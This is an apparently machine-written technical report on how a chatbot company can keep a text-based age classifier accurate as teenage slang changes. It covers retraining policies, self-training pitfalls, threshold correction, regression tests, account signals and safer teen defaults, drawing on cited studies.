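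## Keeping an age classifier accurate as language changes

If an audit shows that a classifier misses more minors than it did a year ago, and language change is the likely cause, the most direct remedy is to retrain it on recent messages from people whose ages the company knows. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured how much newly labeled data can help with a similar task, predicting a US politician's party, Republican or Democrat, from a single tweet. A model trained on tweets from 2015 had an F1 of 48.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2020, while one trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0.

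Part of that gap may come from a change in who was tweeting. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. The need for new labels also varies greatly between tasks. Models that predicted politicians' parties lost an average of 7.7 points for each year between training and test, while those that predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews lost only 0.3.

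### How often to retrain, and on which messages

A company can retrain its classifier on a fixed schedule or when the classifier's errors suggest a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. One policy spread the retrainings evenly over time. Another retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and the third retrained when ADWIN, a statistical test for drift, detected a change in the error rate. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after the data changed, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

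| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-threshold policy often used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change occurred, and ADWIN rarely detected gradual change. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that the correct label arrived right after each prediction, but a chatbot company can't expect to learn users' ages that quickly. Delayed labels would probably make the two error-based policies perform even worse. A fixed schedule therefore looks like the safer choice for slang, with audits between retrainings to catch sudden changes.

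How often to retrain a classifier depends on the cost of retraining, the harm from mistakes and the model's future performance, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025). In the earlier example of replaced slang, the harm from mistakes rises by 500 units for each year the classifier goes without retraining. Retraining once a year is a reasonable starting point because each year one cohort turns 13 and another turns 18. No published study appears to have tested this interval for age classifiers.

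The company also has to decide how far back its training data should go. Older messages provide more examples, but they can teach the classifier links between words and age that no longer hold. In the replaced-slang example, 20% of minors and 50% of young adults write the word in 2030, so a classifier trained only on that year's messages would correctly treat it as a sign of a young adult. A classifier trained on all messages from 2026 to 2030 would treat it as a sign of a minor, because on average 40% of minors and 30% of young adults write it over those five years.

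Mentions of a particular school exam are rarer and probably change more slowly, so a longer window makes sense for them. Each label should give the writer's age when they wrote the message, whatever the window. For example, someone born in 2009 can supply examples of a 16-year-old's writing from 2025 and a 20-year-old's from 2029.

### Labels from the old classifier

Because known ages are scarce, a company might use self-training, in which the old classifier labels new messages and its replacement is trained on those labels. This would not improve accuracy in the replaced-slang example. The old classifier labels everyone who writes the word a minor, and a new one trained on those labels in 2030 would learn the same rule. It would match its training labels 100% of the time but be right about only 35% of people aged 13 to 22.

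Self-training can also make errors worse. It usually keeps only the labels that the old model is confident about. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that confident mistakes then become training data, so the next version repeats them with more confidence and adds more like them to the training set.

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that labelled its own new training data. Its performance suddenly collapsed when other researchers tested it with a more realistic share of malware.

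Alam and colleagues' method does better, partly because it sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless programs. Malware changes faster, so models classify it with less confidence, and a single threshold would exclude too much of it. Teenagers' messages may pose the same problem. A 15-year-old whose slang is new to the classifier would get a low-confidence score, so the most useful messages for retraining would never enter the training data.

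Self-training is more likely to work when language changes slowly and the classifier has other cues. If it can recognise teenagers who mention their homework, it can learn new slang from the same messages. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that a series of small updates can limit the error if each change is small and the share of each group stays the same. In the worst case, though, every update multiplies the error by a constant factor. If that factor were 1.5, an error rate of 5% would reach about 38% after five updates. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much tighter limit under weaker assumptions, but it still assumes that the change between steps is bounded.

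The most favourable evidence for self-labelling comes from *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021), where it improved results on all three tasks tested. For finding names in tweets, adding self-labelled new data to the old human labels worked better than training on new human labels alone. New human labels worked better for the other two tasks. With the BERT language model, they improved F1 by 4.7 points for judging product reviews, compared with 1.6 from self-labelling, and by 9.4 points for identifying the subject of news articles, compared with 1.1.

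Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately chose tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date, such as recognizing "London" as the name of a place. The age that a slang word suggests can change, so their results are weak support for self-labelling ages.

### Further training without ages

A language model can also learn from recent messages that aren't labelled with their writers' ages. For a classifier, developers usually hide some of the words and train the model to predict them. They then train it on labelled examples of the classifier's task.

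In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a language model every three months with another 4.2 million tweets. The version from early 2020 was 7.5% worse at predicting hidden words in tweets from a year later, and 13.7% worse by the end of 2021, while the updated versions showed no such decline. But the classification tasks contained no tweets from after 2018, so the study couldn't show whether the updates help a classifier with new messages.

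Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested whether BERT benefits from training text written in the same month as the comments it classifies, using Reddit comments from 36 consecutive months. They gave BERT a million news comments from a single month, then trained it to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. News comments from the matching month improved word prediction by about 1% compared with news comments from the whole period, but F1 on the forum task was almost the same, at 46.12 with the matching month and 46.02 without. Labelled comments from the matching month made more difference, improving F1 by an average of 5.09% over labelled comments from all 36 months.

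The extra training had mostly taught the model names from the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court nominee. Members of all five forums were discussing the same events, so the names did little to distinguish the forums. An age classifier could likewise learn what a new word means without learning who writes it. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expected the method to work better when new language belongs mainly to one group, which may be truer of teenage slang than of political news.

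Later studies mostly agree that new labels matter more than further training on recent unlabeled text. In Luu and colleagues' test on politicians, further training on tweets from 2020 raised the old model's F1 only from 48.4 to 50.8, while training on new labels gave 78.0. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that outdated labels reduced performance about as much whether or not a model's original training covered the test period.

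More recent work suggests that further training can update a model's knowledge of facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models on web pages collected after their original data ended. Average F1 on questions about later news rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost no loss of general ability. The researchers didn't test whether the models could infer anything about a writer, and they used pages chosen for their educational value, which probably contain little teenage slang. Further training may be a useful addition to new labels, but the evidence doesn't support using it in place of them.

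### Relying on circumstances instead of style

Retraining would be less urgent if a classifier relied on cues that change slowly. Mentions of school, exams and parental rules should outlast slang, but no published study appears to have built an age classifier on these cues and followed it for several years. Jaidka and colleagues found that the association between age and one related topic, finding a place to stay, reversed within four years, but they didn't test clear statements about someone's life.

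The words people use to describe their circumstances can also change. In 2017, England began replacing letter grades with numbers in its GCSE exams, which most pupils take at about 16. A classifier trained before then might not recognise "I need a 7 in maths" as a sign that the writer is a schoolchild. Sometimes the circumstances themselves change. If more people in their twenties live with their parents, a complaint about house rules becomes weaker evidence that the writer is a minor.

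To measure how language change affects accuracy, a company could freeze two age classifiers in the same year, one that uses only style cues and one that uses only life-stage cues. It would then score both every year on new people of the same ages.

Dropping style cues immediately lowers recall, because many conversations reveal nothing about the user's circumstances. A 14-year-old who asks for the plot of a film may never mention school. Suppose 60 of 100 minors reveal their circumstances and a life-stage classifier catches 57 of them. It catches 95% of the minors it has evidence on, but only 57% of all the minors. If style cues would catch half of the other 40, dropping them lowers recall by 20 percentage points. It may be better to keep style cues, retrain the classifier on them often, and limit how much they can raise a score on their own.

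The quotations that Zhang and colleagues required as evidence would also make outdated cues easier to find. A company could count how many of its flags depend on a word that has since spread to adults. Their system identified a larger share of minors with the requirement than without it (recall of 0.904 versus 0.861), though its precision was slightly lower.

### What a new threshold can and cannot repair

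If everyone's score has moved by the same amount, a company can correct for it immediately by changing the threshold, without retraining the classifier. Suppose autocorrect removes informal spellings from everyone's messages and lowers every user's estimated log-odds of being a minor by 1. A threshold probability of 0.1 has log-odds of about −2.2. Lowering the threshold to −3.2, a probability of about 0.04, flags the same people as before.

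The classifier's scores need correcting when the mix of users' ages changes. If minors fall from 20% to 10% of users and people of each age write as before, the company should multiply each user's odds of being a minor by (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8), or about 0.44. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, which become 0.67, or a probability of 0.4. The threshold can stay the same because the harm from each kind of error hasn't changed.

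Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that no longer ranks minors above adults. One measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen minor scores higher than a randomly chosen young adult, counting a tie as half. In the replaced-slang example, this chance falls from 75% in 2026 to 35% in 2030. Random scores would give 50%. Because the classifier produces only two scores, the company would have to flag everyone to catch the minors who don't write the word.

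The ranking has to be checked near the age limit. On the service with 10,000 users, a randomly chosen minor still outranks a randomly chosen adult of any age 54% of the time in 2030, because the scores of the 9,000 older adults haven't changed.

If the classifier misses more minors but still ranks users near 18 by age as well as before, a new threshold may be enough. If it also mistakes more adults for minors, moving the threshold can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

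### Checking new versions against old cases

Before releasing a retrained classifier, a company should check that it still handles the cases the old one got right. Zhang and colleagues used fixed cases this way to decide which changes to their system to accept.

Further training can cause many new mistakes even when a model's average score barely changes. When Öncel and colleagues trained the model Llama 3.1 8B further, its answers went from wrong to right on 16.0% of true-or-false questions about later news, but from right to wrong on 14.2%. An age classifier that changed this much would move many accounts between the adult and teen versions, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

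A test set made up only of old cases would preserve outdated judgements. Suppose it includes a 2021 message in which a 15-year-old writes "rizz", with "minor" as the correct answer. A new version of the classifier may fail this case because it has learned that many 20-year-olds now write the word.

In Luu and colleagues' results, the model trained on tweets from 2020 scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while the older model scored 91.4. Anyone who compared them only on the 2015 tweets would have kept the older model, even though it did far worse on current tweets.

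A classifier's accuracy on old cases also poorly predicts its accuracy on next year's messages. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models do worse as the time between training and test data grows, and that the drop in performance is larger on text written after the training data than on text written before it. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the same asymmetry in the Reddit comments they studied.

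A better test set would separate cases by how long their answers stay valid. "I'm 14" and a mother's remark about her son's maths test should have the same answers every year, so every version of the classifier should pass them. Cases that depend on slang need a date, and the company should replace them each year with messages from people whose ages it has recently confirmed.

### Account signals and a version without text

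Signals from the account can help when slang goes out of date, but they also change over time. The chat platform Discord said in *Safer for Teens, Same Discord for Adults* (2026) that it estimates users' age groups from signals such as how long an account has existed and which kinds of servers, or communities, the user has joined. It said more than 90% of users wouldn't have to confirm their age, but that figure doesn't measure how often the estimates are right.

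Server membership could go out of date much as slang does. If a game is popular with 14-year-olds in 2026 and they stay in its server, the server will be full of 18-year-olds in 2030. Hours of use may also change if schools alter their timetables.

Combining signals helps most when they don't all fail together, so a company should keep a version of its classifier that doesn't use text and score the same audit participants with both versions. The difference between the two versions' errors shows how much the text adds. If the text no longer reduces the total harm, the company can switch to the version without text right away.

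### Verification and protections for everyone

A company will remain unsure of some users' ages whichever signals it uses. Discord offers several options to users it can't automatically confirm as adults, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*. Discord says some of these options require neither an identity document nor a selfie.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using a text estimate alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and recommend human review and appeals for uncertain cases. On that view, a service shouldn't close an account just because its owner writes like a teenager. Applying teen rules until the user verifies their age would be a milder response.

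Some protections, such as reminders to take breaks or a rule that the chatbot must not imply it has feelings, could apply to everyone because they would inconvenience most adults little. Minors the classifier missed would still receive them, so each miss would do less harm. If that harm fell from 9 units to 4 while the harm of misrouting an adult stayed at 1, the threshold formula would raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, and the classifier would misroute fewer adults. Restrictions on violent or sexual fiction are harder to apply to everyone because many adults have good reasons to want such fiction.

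### Making the safer version the default

A company could go further and give the teen version to every user who hasn't verified they are an adult, as the Youth AI Safety Institute recommends. The protections would then apply from the first message. A change in slang couldn't cause the service to miss a minor, and a false date of birth wouldn't be enough to get the adult version.

The default would disadvantage adults who have no suitable document or don't want to share one. Some minors might still pass as adults by borrowing a document.

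The choice between the safer default and the classifier depends on how many users each misroutes and how harmful each error is. Suppose that in the earlier service with 100 minors and 900 adults, 70% of adults verify when they need to and no minor passes as an adult. Count misrouting an adult as one unit of harm and missing a minor as nine. The safer default leaves 270 adults under the teen rules, for 270 units of harm. The classifier with 88% recall leaves about 14 misrouted adults and 12 missed minors, for about 122 units.

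The default would do less harm than the classifier if drift lowered the classifier's recall below about 72%. Without drift, the default would do less harm only if more than about 87% of adults verified their age. These totals don't include the effort and loss of privacy of verifying. Under the default, 630 adults would go through verification, compared with about 31 under the classifier.

The case for a safer default is therefore stronger for particular features than for a whole service. A company could require age verification for erotic chats, where missing a minor would be especially harmful, and use age estimates for milder restrictions. But if it had no recent evidence that its classifier worked, it would have good reason to extend the default to the whole service.

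### An operating rule

The following rule is a synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard. It assumes a yearly audit that tests the classifier on people whose ages are known, with separate results for minors and for adults aged 18 to 22.

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| A year has passed since the last retraining | Retrain on recent messages with known ages, even if errors seem stable |
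| Recall falls by eight percentage points, or misrouting of young adults rises by five, and the ranking near 18 has worsened | Retrain early, without using the old classifier's labels as true ages |
| Errors change but the ranking near 18 holds | Correct the scores or change the threshold, then test the result on new people |
| The adult version becomes more or less risky for minors | Recalculate the threshold |
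| Text no longer reduces total harm, or the last audit is more than a year old | Withdraw the text signal, and use verification or the safer default for uncertain users until a new version passes an audit |

The limits of eight and five points match the changes that a yearly audit of about 330 minors and 435 young adults could usually detect: a fall in recall from 88% to 80% and a rise in misrouting from 5% to 10%. A service where a missed minor could come to serious harm should act on smaller changes, and would need a larger audit to detect them.
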